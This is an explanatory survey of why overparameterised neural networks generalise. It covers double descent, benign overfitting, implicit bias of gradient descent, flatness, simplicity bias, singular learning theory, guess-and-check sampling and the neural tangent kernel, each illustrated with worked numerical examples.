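As Li and Xu widened their MNIST networks from about 6 million to 115 million weights, this measure fell from 64 million to 48 million, while the VC dimension rose more than twentyfold. The real gap stayed at around two percentage points without a clear trend. The new measure's steady decline doesn't match this exactly, but it is much closer than the VC dimension's growth. On CIFAR-10, where they tested deeper networks of a different type, both the measure and the real gap fell overall as the networks grew.

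The numbers are still far too large to certify anything. Dividing 48 million by MNIST's 60,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 28 before any constants, which is as vacuous as the cap of 15 from counting weights. The version of the bound that Li and Xu can prove without further conditions also depends on the unknown distribution of the data. To calculate it from the training examples alone, they have to assume that these examples reveal nearly all the directions that matter. They list proving this from simpler properties of the network as an open problem. Their work therefore offers a possible explanation of why extra width need not hurt, but no usable guarantee for any of the networks they trained.

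## Since 2018: how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well

A network that memorises thousands of wrong labels and still learns to recognise new pictures goes against standard advice in statistics. Textbooks divide a model's error on new data into bias and variance. If the same kind of model were trained on many different training sets, bias would be the error in the models' average prediction, and variance would be the error that comes from their differences. A model with too few adjustable numbers has high bias because it can't represent the pattern. Making it larger reduces the bias but raises the variance, because the model starts to overfit. Error on new examples therefore falls and then rises in a U shape as models grow, and the usual advice is to pick a size near the bottom. Fitting the training data exactly, noise included, is called interpolation and is well past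 that point.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to larger models. They varied the number of random features computed from each of 10,000 MNIST digits, and trained only the weights that combined the features. When many sets of weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The error on new digits followed the usual U up to 10,000 features, one per training image. At that size the model fitted its training data exactly but did no better than guessing on new digits, getting about nine in ten wrong. With more features the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent.

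They found the same shape in random forests and in networks with one hidden layer. For networks trained on 4,000 images of digits, the test error peaked at around 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, because the networks had to fit ten outputs for each image, or 40,000 numbers in all. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists papers showing that researchers had seen such peaks in simple learning models by about 1990. The peaks are easy to miss because they are narrow and developers often stop training once the test error stops improving.

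### Width, training time and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in modern networks. In one experiment they trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. They varied only the network's width, up to the standard 64 channels in the first layer, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the training set. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit their training labels, and then fell again.

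To predict where the peak should be, they defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples it can fit with almost no error. The peak comes when this number is close to the size of the training set. Wrong labels and data augmentation make a training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak towards wider networks.

Longer training also lets a network fit more examples, so test error can peak partway through training. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the test error of a wide network fell, rose and then fell again during a single run. A medium-sized network could only just fit the data by the end of training. Its test error fell and then rose without falling again, so stopping early would have given a better result.

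Adding training data can even make a model predict worse. A larger training set takes a larger model to fit, so extra examples can move a model that was well past the peak back onto it. For some sizes of translation network, training on 18,000 examples gave worse results than training on 4,000.

These effects are strongest when some labels are wrong. With clean labels, ResNet18 showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but a peak on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is therefore a poor guide to choosing the size of a language model, but it shows that the U is not a general law.

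Nakkiran and colleagues admit that their hypothesis is informal. It doesn't define how far from the peak is far enough, and it predicts where the peak will be without explaining why it occurs. To explain the peak, we need a model simple enough to solve.

### One hundred examples

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Suppose we have *n* = 100 training examples and *p* uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. The true answer is a weighted sum of all *p* features plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The squares of the true weights add up to *r*² = 1 whatever *p* is, so each feature matters less on average as *p* grows. Beyond 100 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent finds this solution by itself if the weights start at zero.

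Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give formulas for the excess error, the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the best possible ones:

- σ² × *p*/(*n* − *p*), if *p* is less than *n*
- *r*² × (1 − *n*/*p*) + σ² × *n*/(*p* − *n*), if *p* is greater than *n*

These are limits for large problems, so the figures for 100 examples are approximate.

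| Features | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 100 | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| 110 | 2.50 | 0.09 | 2.59 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

For comparison, a model that ignores the features and always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

The peak comes at 100 because 100 equations in 100 unknowns have exactly one solution, so a model that fits the data exactly must use it, even if it predicts badly. Two training examples with two features each show the problem. Suppose the features are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true answer is always the first feature. Both labels should then be 1, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. If noise raises the second label to 1.1, the only weights that fit are 0 and 1. For a new example with features (1, −1), the model then predicts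 −1 when the answer is 1. The training examples differ by only 0.1 in one feature, so fitting an error of 0.1 in one label changes each weight by 1.

Now add a third feature that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. The model can account for most of the noise with a weight of about 0.1 on this feature, so the smallest change in the weights that fits the noise has a length of about 0.1, compared with 1.4 before. Extra features let the model fit the same noise with smaller changes in its weights, which is why the noise column shrinks again after 100. In a ten-point example from Belkin and colleagues, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the overall size of the weights from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve smoother.

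The missed signal grows because 100 examples can determine the true weights in at most 100 directions. With 1,000 features, that is a tenth of the space, so the model misses about 0.9 of the signal.

So the second fall in error does not by itself make a large model good. Past the peak, the error in the table falls to a low of 0.75 at 200 features, then climbs back towards 1. With 1,000 features, the noise adds little error, but the model has learned very little. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights instead of fitting the data exactly, would only reduce this model's error from 0.93 to about 0.92, even with the best possible penalty. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) makes the general point that fitting noise can add almost no error compared with the best-tuned model, whether or not that model can learn the pattern.

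The error in the table does not fall at first, because the model always includes every relevant feature. If some relevant features are missing, adding features also improves what the model can express. Hastie and colleagues show that the lowest error can then lie beyond the peak.

The formulas also reproduce the effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines, in which extra data can make predictions worse. With 110 features, the excess error is 0.75 for 50 examples, 2.59 for 100 and 0.25 for 220.

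### Where the noise can go

A model that fits noisy data exactly can also predict well in absolute terms. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. The data should vary strongly in only a few directions compared with the number of examples, and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. A direction here is a particular combination of features, such as the overall brightness of a picture. The model can then learn the pattern from the strong directions and fit the noise using the weak ones. The total variation in the weak directions must also be small enough not to obscure the pattern.

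Suppose again that there are 100 examples, with five strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If noise has raised one label by 0.5, the model can absorb this by adding 0.05 times that example's weak part to its weights, which raises its prediction by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A new example's weak part is unrelated to the old one's, and multiplying the two typically gives only about 0.1 in either direction, so the prediction for the new example moves by about 0.005. The effects of all 100 noisy labels partly cancel and together move that prediction by about 0.05, which adds only 0.0025 to the squared error.

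In symbols, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in the different directions, from largest to smallest. Bartlett and colleagues define two "effective ranks" for the directions that remain after the *k* strongest:

- *r*ₖ = (sum of λᵢ for *i* > *k*) / λₖ₊₁
- *R*ₖ = (sum of λᵢ for *i* > *k*)² / (sum of λᵢ² for *i* > *k*)

Both count the remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and give less if a few dominate. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least a constant times *n*. This is the number of strong directions. Up to constant factors, the error from noise is then

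σ² × (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*ₖ\*).

The term *k*\*/*n* is the ordinary error from estimating *k*\* weights from noisy data, and *n*/*R*ₖ\* is the error that noise adds through the weak directions. Overfitting is benign if both terms and *r*₀/*n* shrink to zero as *n* grows. The condition on *r*₀/*n* keeps the weak directions from obscuring the pattern.

In the example, *k*\* is 5, *R*₅ is 10,000 and *r*₀ is 15, so the three ratios are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.15. If the pattern lies entirely in the strong directions, the total excess error is about 0.02. For 1,000 equal features, *n*/*R*₀ is a tolerable 0.1, but *r*₀/*n* is 10. Equal features can never meet the condition, because there would have to be many more features than examples to hide the noise, but many fewer features than examples to learn the pattern.

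If the data vary in infinitely many directions, and the variances don't change with the number of examples, the variances must shrink from one direction to the next barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and every direction has a little random variation.

### From linear models to deep networks

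A very wide network can behave almost like a linear model if training barely changes its weights. Hastie and colleagues use this to connect their results to deep learning, but caution that ordinary networks also learn their features, which could change the results. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that double descent has a rigorous explanation in linear and related models, but that a complete theory "remains elusive".

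Results for networks themselves are mixed. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), nearly all the proofs of benign overfitting in networks require data with many more dimensions than examples. When the number of dimensions is fixed, which is often more realistic, fitting noise can do lasting harm. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites experiments in which the usual outcome is "tempered" overfitting, where the noise doesn't ruin the prediction but leaves some error that more data doesn't remove.

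*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes image networks trained on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, with each car labelled at random. The larger networks did best on new images after they had fitted every random label. Existing analyses of shallow networks predict that training should stop before the network fits the noise, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

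### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher at New York University, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, a model can be flexible enough to fit any data and still predict well, as long as it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit.

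His main example is a polynomial with a very large number of terms and a penalty that grows with the power of *x*:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

With γ = 2, a weight of 1 on *x* adds 2 to the penalty, while the same weight on *x*¹⁰ adds 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line. If they are pure noise, it can still fit every point by using the high powers, despite the larger penalty. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction such as allowing only quadratic curves. In his tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial for every size of training set.

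He also repeats Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels, but uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can be equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many features. The Gaussian process behaves much as their networks did.

Wilson's formal account uses the family of bounds that includes the compression bounds for language models. Each possible solution *h* gets, in advance, a share P(*h*) of a total of 1, and ln(1/P(*h*)) replaces ln|H|. A solution with a large share has a tight guarantee however many others the class contains. One such bound caps the error of an image network with millions of weights at 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

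These examples show that benign overfitting and double descent are not unique to deep networks. Wilson regards three other properties as relatively distinctive, the most important being representation learning. A polynomial's features are fixed in advance, whereas a network learns which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can represent them almost identically. The second property is the range of problems one type of network can handle. For example, language models trained only to continue text can make competitive forecasts of numerical series. The third is mode connectivity. Separate training runs end at different weights, but researchers can usually find a path between them along which the training loss stays close to zero.

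### What a preference leaves unexplained

The regression with 1,000 equal features had an excess error of 0.93, while the one with five strong directions and 10,000 weak ones had an excess error of about 0.02. Both used the minimum-norm rule and the same number of examples, so the difference came only from the data. A preference for minimum-norm solutions therefore can't explain good prediction on its own.

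Training's preference for certain solutions can even make a model worse on new data. Diffusion models generate pictures by learning to remove random noise that has been added to their training images. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion networks of 29,000 to 240 million weights on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. In their account, the loss on new images falls, peaks and falls again as networks grow, but it levels off above its first minimum. Training still favours solutions that work well on fresh noisy copies of the training images. The best possible solution to that task, however, pulls every picture back towards a training image, so the network memorises its training set. Large networks gave the best results only when training stopped early.

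Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" hides this dependence on the data. How simple a solution is depends on the language used to describe it. The curves sin(α*x*) seem very simple because they have only one adjustable number, yet with the right α they can match any labels on any number of suitably chosen points. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that every prediction method favours what is simple in *some* language, so identifying a network's preference "can only be a starting point".

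Wilson's bounds are theorems and hold for any data, but they give a useful number only if the trained network compresses well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this depends on the learning problem. Real data may have the right kind of structure because the world does, or partly because of how people collect and organise data. Either claim needs its own evidence.

The preference in Wilson's polynomial comes from an explicit penalty. An ordinary network trained without regularisation has no such penalty, so any preference it has must come from something else. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller networks do, and he calls why this happens an open question.

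## Since 2018: what makes training choose a solution that generalises

When a large network trains without regularisation, many weight settings fit its training data, and the training error doesn't distinguish those that work on new data from those that don't. In linear regression, the answer is known, because gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution. For deep networks, researchers have two main explanations. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may tend to reach particular solutions, which is known as its implicit bias. Or the architecture may make most of the settings that fit the data generalise, so almost any method of finding one would work.

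### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied which solution gradient descent approaches when it trains a weighted sum to sort examples into two categories. They assumed that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum classifies every training example correctly. Usually infinitely many do. The margin of a solution is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the widest margin, although the loss has no term for the margin.

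The usual loss for this task is ln(1 + e^−*u*), where *u* is the output, counted as positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary. This loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by making the weights larger, and they grow without limit. Doubling all the weights doesn't move the boundary, which depends only on their proportions.

The proof depends on how strongly each example pulls on the weights. For large *u*, the pull is approximately proportional to e^−*u*. If one example has *u* = 1 and another, further from the boundary, has *u* = 2, the nearer one pulls about 2.7 times as hard by this formula. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the values are 10 and 20, and the nearer example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. From then on, almost everything training adds to the weights comes from the examples nearest the boundary. A solution built only from the nearest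 examples, all equally near, is the one with the widest margin.

Training approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. After *t* steps the loss is proportional to 1/*t*, but the distance from that direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln *t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to continue training after the network gets every training example right.

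*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the result to minimum-norm regression, because both identify one solution among infinitely many that fit. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks in which scaling up the weights scales up the output in a regular way. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images, the margin kept growing after the training error had reached zero.

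However, a widest-margin solution exists for any separable data, including data with random labels, so the theorem can't by itself explain good predictions. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) supplies the missing condition. If the whole data distribution has a margin γ, the error on new examples after *T* steps on *m* examples is at most about

1/(γ²*T*) + 1/(γ²*m*),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With a margin of 0.1, 10,000 steps and 10,000 examples, this comes to 0.02. With a margin of 0.01 it comes to 2, which is vacuous. The guarantee depends on the data as much as on gradient descent.

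The preference is also specific to plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the learning rate for each weight, has a different bias. Networks trained with Adam generalise too, so this kind of margin can't be the whole explanation.

### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better because they take less information to describe, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts. One digit is enough to record a weight that works anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but a weight that works only between 0.5170 and 0.5172 needs four.

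*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) connected flatness to the optimiser. Developers typically estimate each gradient from a batch of 32 to 512 examples, and networks trained with much larger batches tend to do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to sharp minima and small ones to flat minima. They attributed this to the noise in gradients estimated from small batches, which can shake the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one.

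Batch size is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that training for more updates closes the gap in generalisation between large and small batches. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports no loss of accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images when the learning rate starts low and rises to a value scaled to the batch size.

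A more basic objection came from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Take a network with just two weights, which multiplies its input by *b* and then by *a*. Its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, so the loss is (*ab* − 1)². The weights *a* = 1, *b* = 1 fit perfectly, and so do *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1. Both settings compute exactly the same function. Now raise *b* by 0.1 in each:

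| Weights | *ab* after raising *b* by 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

By this test the second minimum is a hundred times sharper, and a larger *a* would make it sharper still. The same trick works in deep networks of ReLU units, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore differ in sharpness by any amount, so sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

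One remedy, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to *b* is 2 at the first minimum and 200 at the second, but multiplying by *b*² gives 2 for both. However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes that rescaling individual units, rather than whole layers, can still change such measures.

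Sharpness does affect where gradient descent can settle. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights can stay at the first minimum but not at the second. If *b* is 0.001 too high there, the next step leaves it 0.019 too low. Large learning rates steer training away from sharp minima in this way even without noise. LMU's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), which summarises work by Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues, says this effect may conflict with a preference for small weights. The researchers found that, near the largest learning rate at which training remains stable, neither flatness nor small weights alone could explain generalisation, and balancing the two gave the best results.

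### Random weights and simple functions

The architecture could favour simple solutions before any training takes place. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs *a* × (*x* − *b*) when its input *x* is above *b*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and *a* and *b* are drawn at random between −2 and 2. In a quarter of draws, *b* is above 1 and the unit outputs 0 for every input, whatever *a* is. A function that stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 1 needs *a* near 1 and *b* near 0.5, and the chance that both land within 0.01 of those values is 1 in 40,000.

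Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis looked for this effect in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 hidden units and one yes-or-no output (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. When the weights were drawn at random, some rules came up again and again. If all the rules were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no rule twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the most and least likely rules differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude.

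The common rules were all simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 answers compressed well. Probability also went with the length of the shortest logical formula for a rule. This fits a general result from information theory, which caps the probability of a function *f* at

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−α*K*(*f*) + β),

where *K*(*f*) approximates the length of the shortest description of *f*, and α and β depend on the network but not on *f*. The cap doesn't prove that a network has such a bias, but it describes the form the bias must take. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger image network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. When they trained the small network on complex rules, it generalised badly, as expected.

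They also connected this bias to a PAC-Bayes bound. Let P be the probability that random weights fit all *n* training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of the random networks that fit satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2*n*/δ)) / (*n* − 1).

Suppose there are 1,000 examples in two categories, δ is 0.05, and one in a million random networks fits all the examples. The bound on the error is then about 2.4%. If the labels are random, the chance that a random network fits them averages one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound rises to 51%, no better than guessing. The bound therefore passes the random-label test, which the VC dimension failed.

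It applies to trained networks only if stochastic gradient descent picks roughly evenly from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues state this as an informal assumption, and the main dispute about their explanation is whether it holds.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more precise account of why some functions have many more weight settings than others. It asks how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most ε, then for small ε

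volume of acceptable weights ≈ constant × ε^λ,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more settings remain as ε shrinks.

For the ReLU function with the bend at 0.5, λ is 1, because both weights have to be right and each contributes ½. For the two-weight network with *ab* = 1, λ is ½, because one weight can make up for an error in the other. For the ReLU unit that always outputs 0, λ is 0, because a quarter of all settings compute that function exactly and still qualify however strict the standard becomes.

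In an ordinary statistical model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be much smaller, so counting the weights can overstate the network's complexity. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* makes this point in claiming that "overparametrized" models aren't really overparametrised. λ also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. It is ½ both at *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and at *a* = 10, *b* = 0.1, because rescaling the weights doesn't change how the volume shrinks.

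The theory's main results concern a Bayesian learner, which chooses weights at random but gives settings that fit the data well a higher probability. With *n* examples, such a learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ ln *n*.

Suppose that one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 50 lower. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss counts 10 against the region and the lower coefficient counts about 345 in its favour, so the learner selects this simpler region. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 576, so it selects the region that fits better. If the model can represent the true pattern, the learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/*n*. This is an estimate of the actual excess for large *n*, not an upper bound.

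Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so these results apply to it only to the extent that it behaves like one. The theory also does not explain why real data should lead to solutions with low learning coefficients.

### Guess and check

Researchers can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser by drawing all the weights at random, repeatedly, and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. These networks show what the architecture does without the optimiser. Random answers fit 16 examples in two categories only once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about four billion, so this method works only for tiny training sets.

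In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that such networks were about as accurate as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. They used LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights, on pairs of categories from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. Their explanation, which they called the volume hypothesis, was that of the weight settings that fit the training images, those that generalise take up far more space than those that don't. Some settings fit the training images and got all 10,000 test images wrong, but random draws practically never found them.

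Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses after scaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the test by Chiang and colleagues, which had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network got every training image right, its loss was tiny and training almost stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. From standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. Random answers would score about 50%, so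 the architecture accounted for most of the improvement over chance, but gradient descent removed about three quarters of the remaining errors.

Peleg and Hein also used the networks from guess and check as starting points for gradient descent. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, yet further training improved almost all of them on new images.

Wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with guess and check, so the optimiser produced that benefit. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and no better or worse with gradient descent, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline. But these training sets had at most 32 images, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had found the opposite on a small artificial dataset of spirals, where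 the typical network that fitted the training data became more accurate with depth.

In 2025, theorists studied this question for matrix factorisation, a simplified problem in which the layers' weights are multiplied together to reproduce a partly known table of numbers. They proved that guess and check does worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The result on width was, to their knowledge, the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

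### A small network inside a large one

In *Deep lifts*, Sunil Madhow and Yu-Xiang Wang prove that random fitting weights can nevertheless generalise in deep networks of ReLU units. The condition is that some much smaller network can explain the data. Suppose the small network has *d* layers of *w* units and the large one has *D* layers of *W* units. With *n* training examples, the error of a random large network that fits is at most about

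*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Some of the large network's units copy the small network, with weights close to the originals. The remaining units have strongly negative biases, which keep their outputs at zero, so the weights on their outgoing connections can take any value. Since most of the large network's weights are of this kind, the settings that imitate the small network fill a very large volume. Settings that predict badly can match every training example only by luck, so their share shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

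For a small network with 3 layers of 10 units inside a large one with 10 layers of 1,000, the numerator is 300,000. Counting the large network's weights instead, about 9 million, would require roughly 30 times as many examples. The bound still gets worse as *W* grows, so it can show that extra width does limited harm but not why it helps. If a constant share of the labels are wrong, the guaranteed error is roughly that share multiplied by *W*. With 1,000 units per layer, 1% of wrong labels is enough to make the guarantee vacuous.

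### Hundreds of training images

Experiments on larger training sets need a way to count the networks that fit the data without relying on finding them by chance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses a method from physics called the Wang–Landau algorithm, which changes a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of training and test accuracy adds a penalty that makes the algorithm less likely to return there. The accumulated penalties provide an estimate of how many weight settings produce each combination. To make the counting possible, the paper restricts every weight to +1 or −1.

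The table shows accuracy on new images for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all the settings that fit. There are ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
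| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They think this explains why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 images, found a clear advantage for gradient descent, while Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and another sampling method, often found that typical fitting networks did as well or better.

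The trend depends partly on the measure. With 30 training images from MNIST, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many, so the optimiser's advantage grew by that measure. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank by both the error ratio and the gap in percentage points. One of the other two architectures, a deeper network, was also an exception, as its gap on MNIST widened from 8 to almost 13 points between 300 and 600 images.

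The results on width also differ from Peleg and Hein's. A network with twice as many hidden units did slightly better under random sampling in five of the six comparisons, so some of the benefit of width may come from the architecture. Extra depth had mixed effects.

The longest of these counts took 645 hours for 600 images, so nobody can yet apply the method to networks of practical size. For those networks, researchers can only swap optimisers. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training the image network VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two that used no gradients. All 13 resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well. This counts against any explanation that relies on the noise of small batches or on a particular update rule. It is weaker evidence than guess and check that the architecture explains generalisation, because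 all 13 optimisers could share a bias that random sampling lacks.

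## Since 2018: theories that predict how networks learn

Generalisation bounds have to hold for every dataset or every network they cover, which is a large part of why they are so loose. Since about 2018, many theorists have given up that guarantee and tried instead to calculate what an ordinary training run will do, precisely enough for an experiment to prove them wrong. Simon and colleagues describe this work as preferring accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

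One case that can be solved by hand is a network learning two unrelated patterns, whose correct strengths are 4 and 1, with half the squared error as the loss. If each pattern has a single weight that starts at zero, a learning rate of 0.01 closes 1% of the remaining distance at every step, so both patterns are half learned after about 69 steps. If each pattern instead has two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, its strength is *a* × *b*, and each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. When all the weights start at 0.01, learning is therefore very slow until they have grown. The stronger pattern reaches half its strength after about 130 steps and the weaker one after about 460, so adding a layer makes the network learn the stronger pattern first.

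### The neural tangent kernel

Real networks are too complicated to solve this way, but very wide ones are simpler. LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, traces the history in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). Radford Neal noted in 1994 that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is a Gaussian process. Two groups extended this to deep networks around 2018, and researchers then used the neural tangent kernel to describe how such networks change during training.

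The idea is to replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights:

new output ≈ starting output + Σ (change in weight *i*) × (slope of the output for weight *i*).

This is a linear model with one feature per weight. The features are the slopes at the start of training, and they stay fixed. Write *f*(*x*) for the output on input *x* and θᵢ for the *i*-th weight. The kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their slopes:

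*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σᵢ ∂*f*(*x*)/∂θᵢ × ∂*f*(*x*′)/∂θᵢ.

The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much training on *x*′ affects the output for *x*. If the output for *x*′ is too low by *e*, one step of gradient descent on that example raises the output for *x* by about η × *e* × *K*(*x*, *x*′), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 0.5 and a kernel value of 2, the output for *x* rises by about 0.1. If the kernel value is 0, the output for *x* stays about the same.

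A wide network can change its output while hardly changing its weights. Take a network with one input and 10,000 hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight *b*. The output is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by a weight *a*, with the total divided by √10,000 = 100. All 20,000 weights start at +1 or −1 at random. Suppose the input is 1 and the output should rise by 1. Moving one weight by a full unit changes the output by only 0.01, but gradient descent moves all the weights in a useful direction at once, so each needs to move only 0.005: 20,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 1. With 100 hidden units, each weight would have to move ten times as far. In the wide network, the slopes are almost the same after training as before, so the kernel calculated at the start stays accurate.

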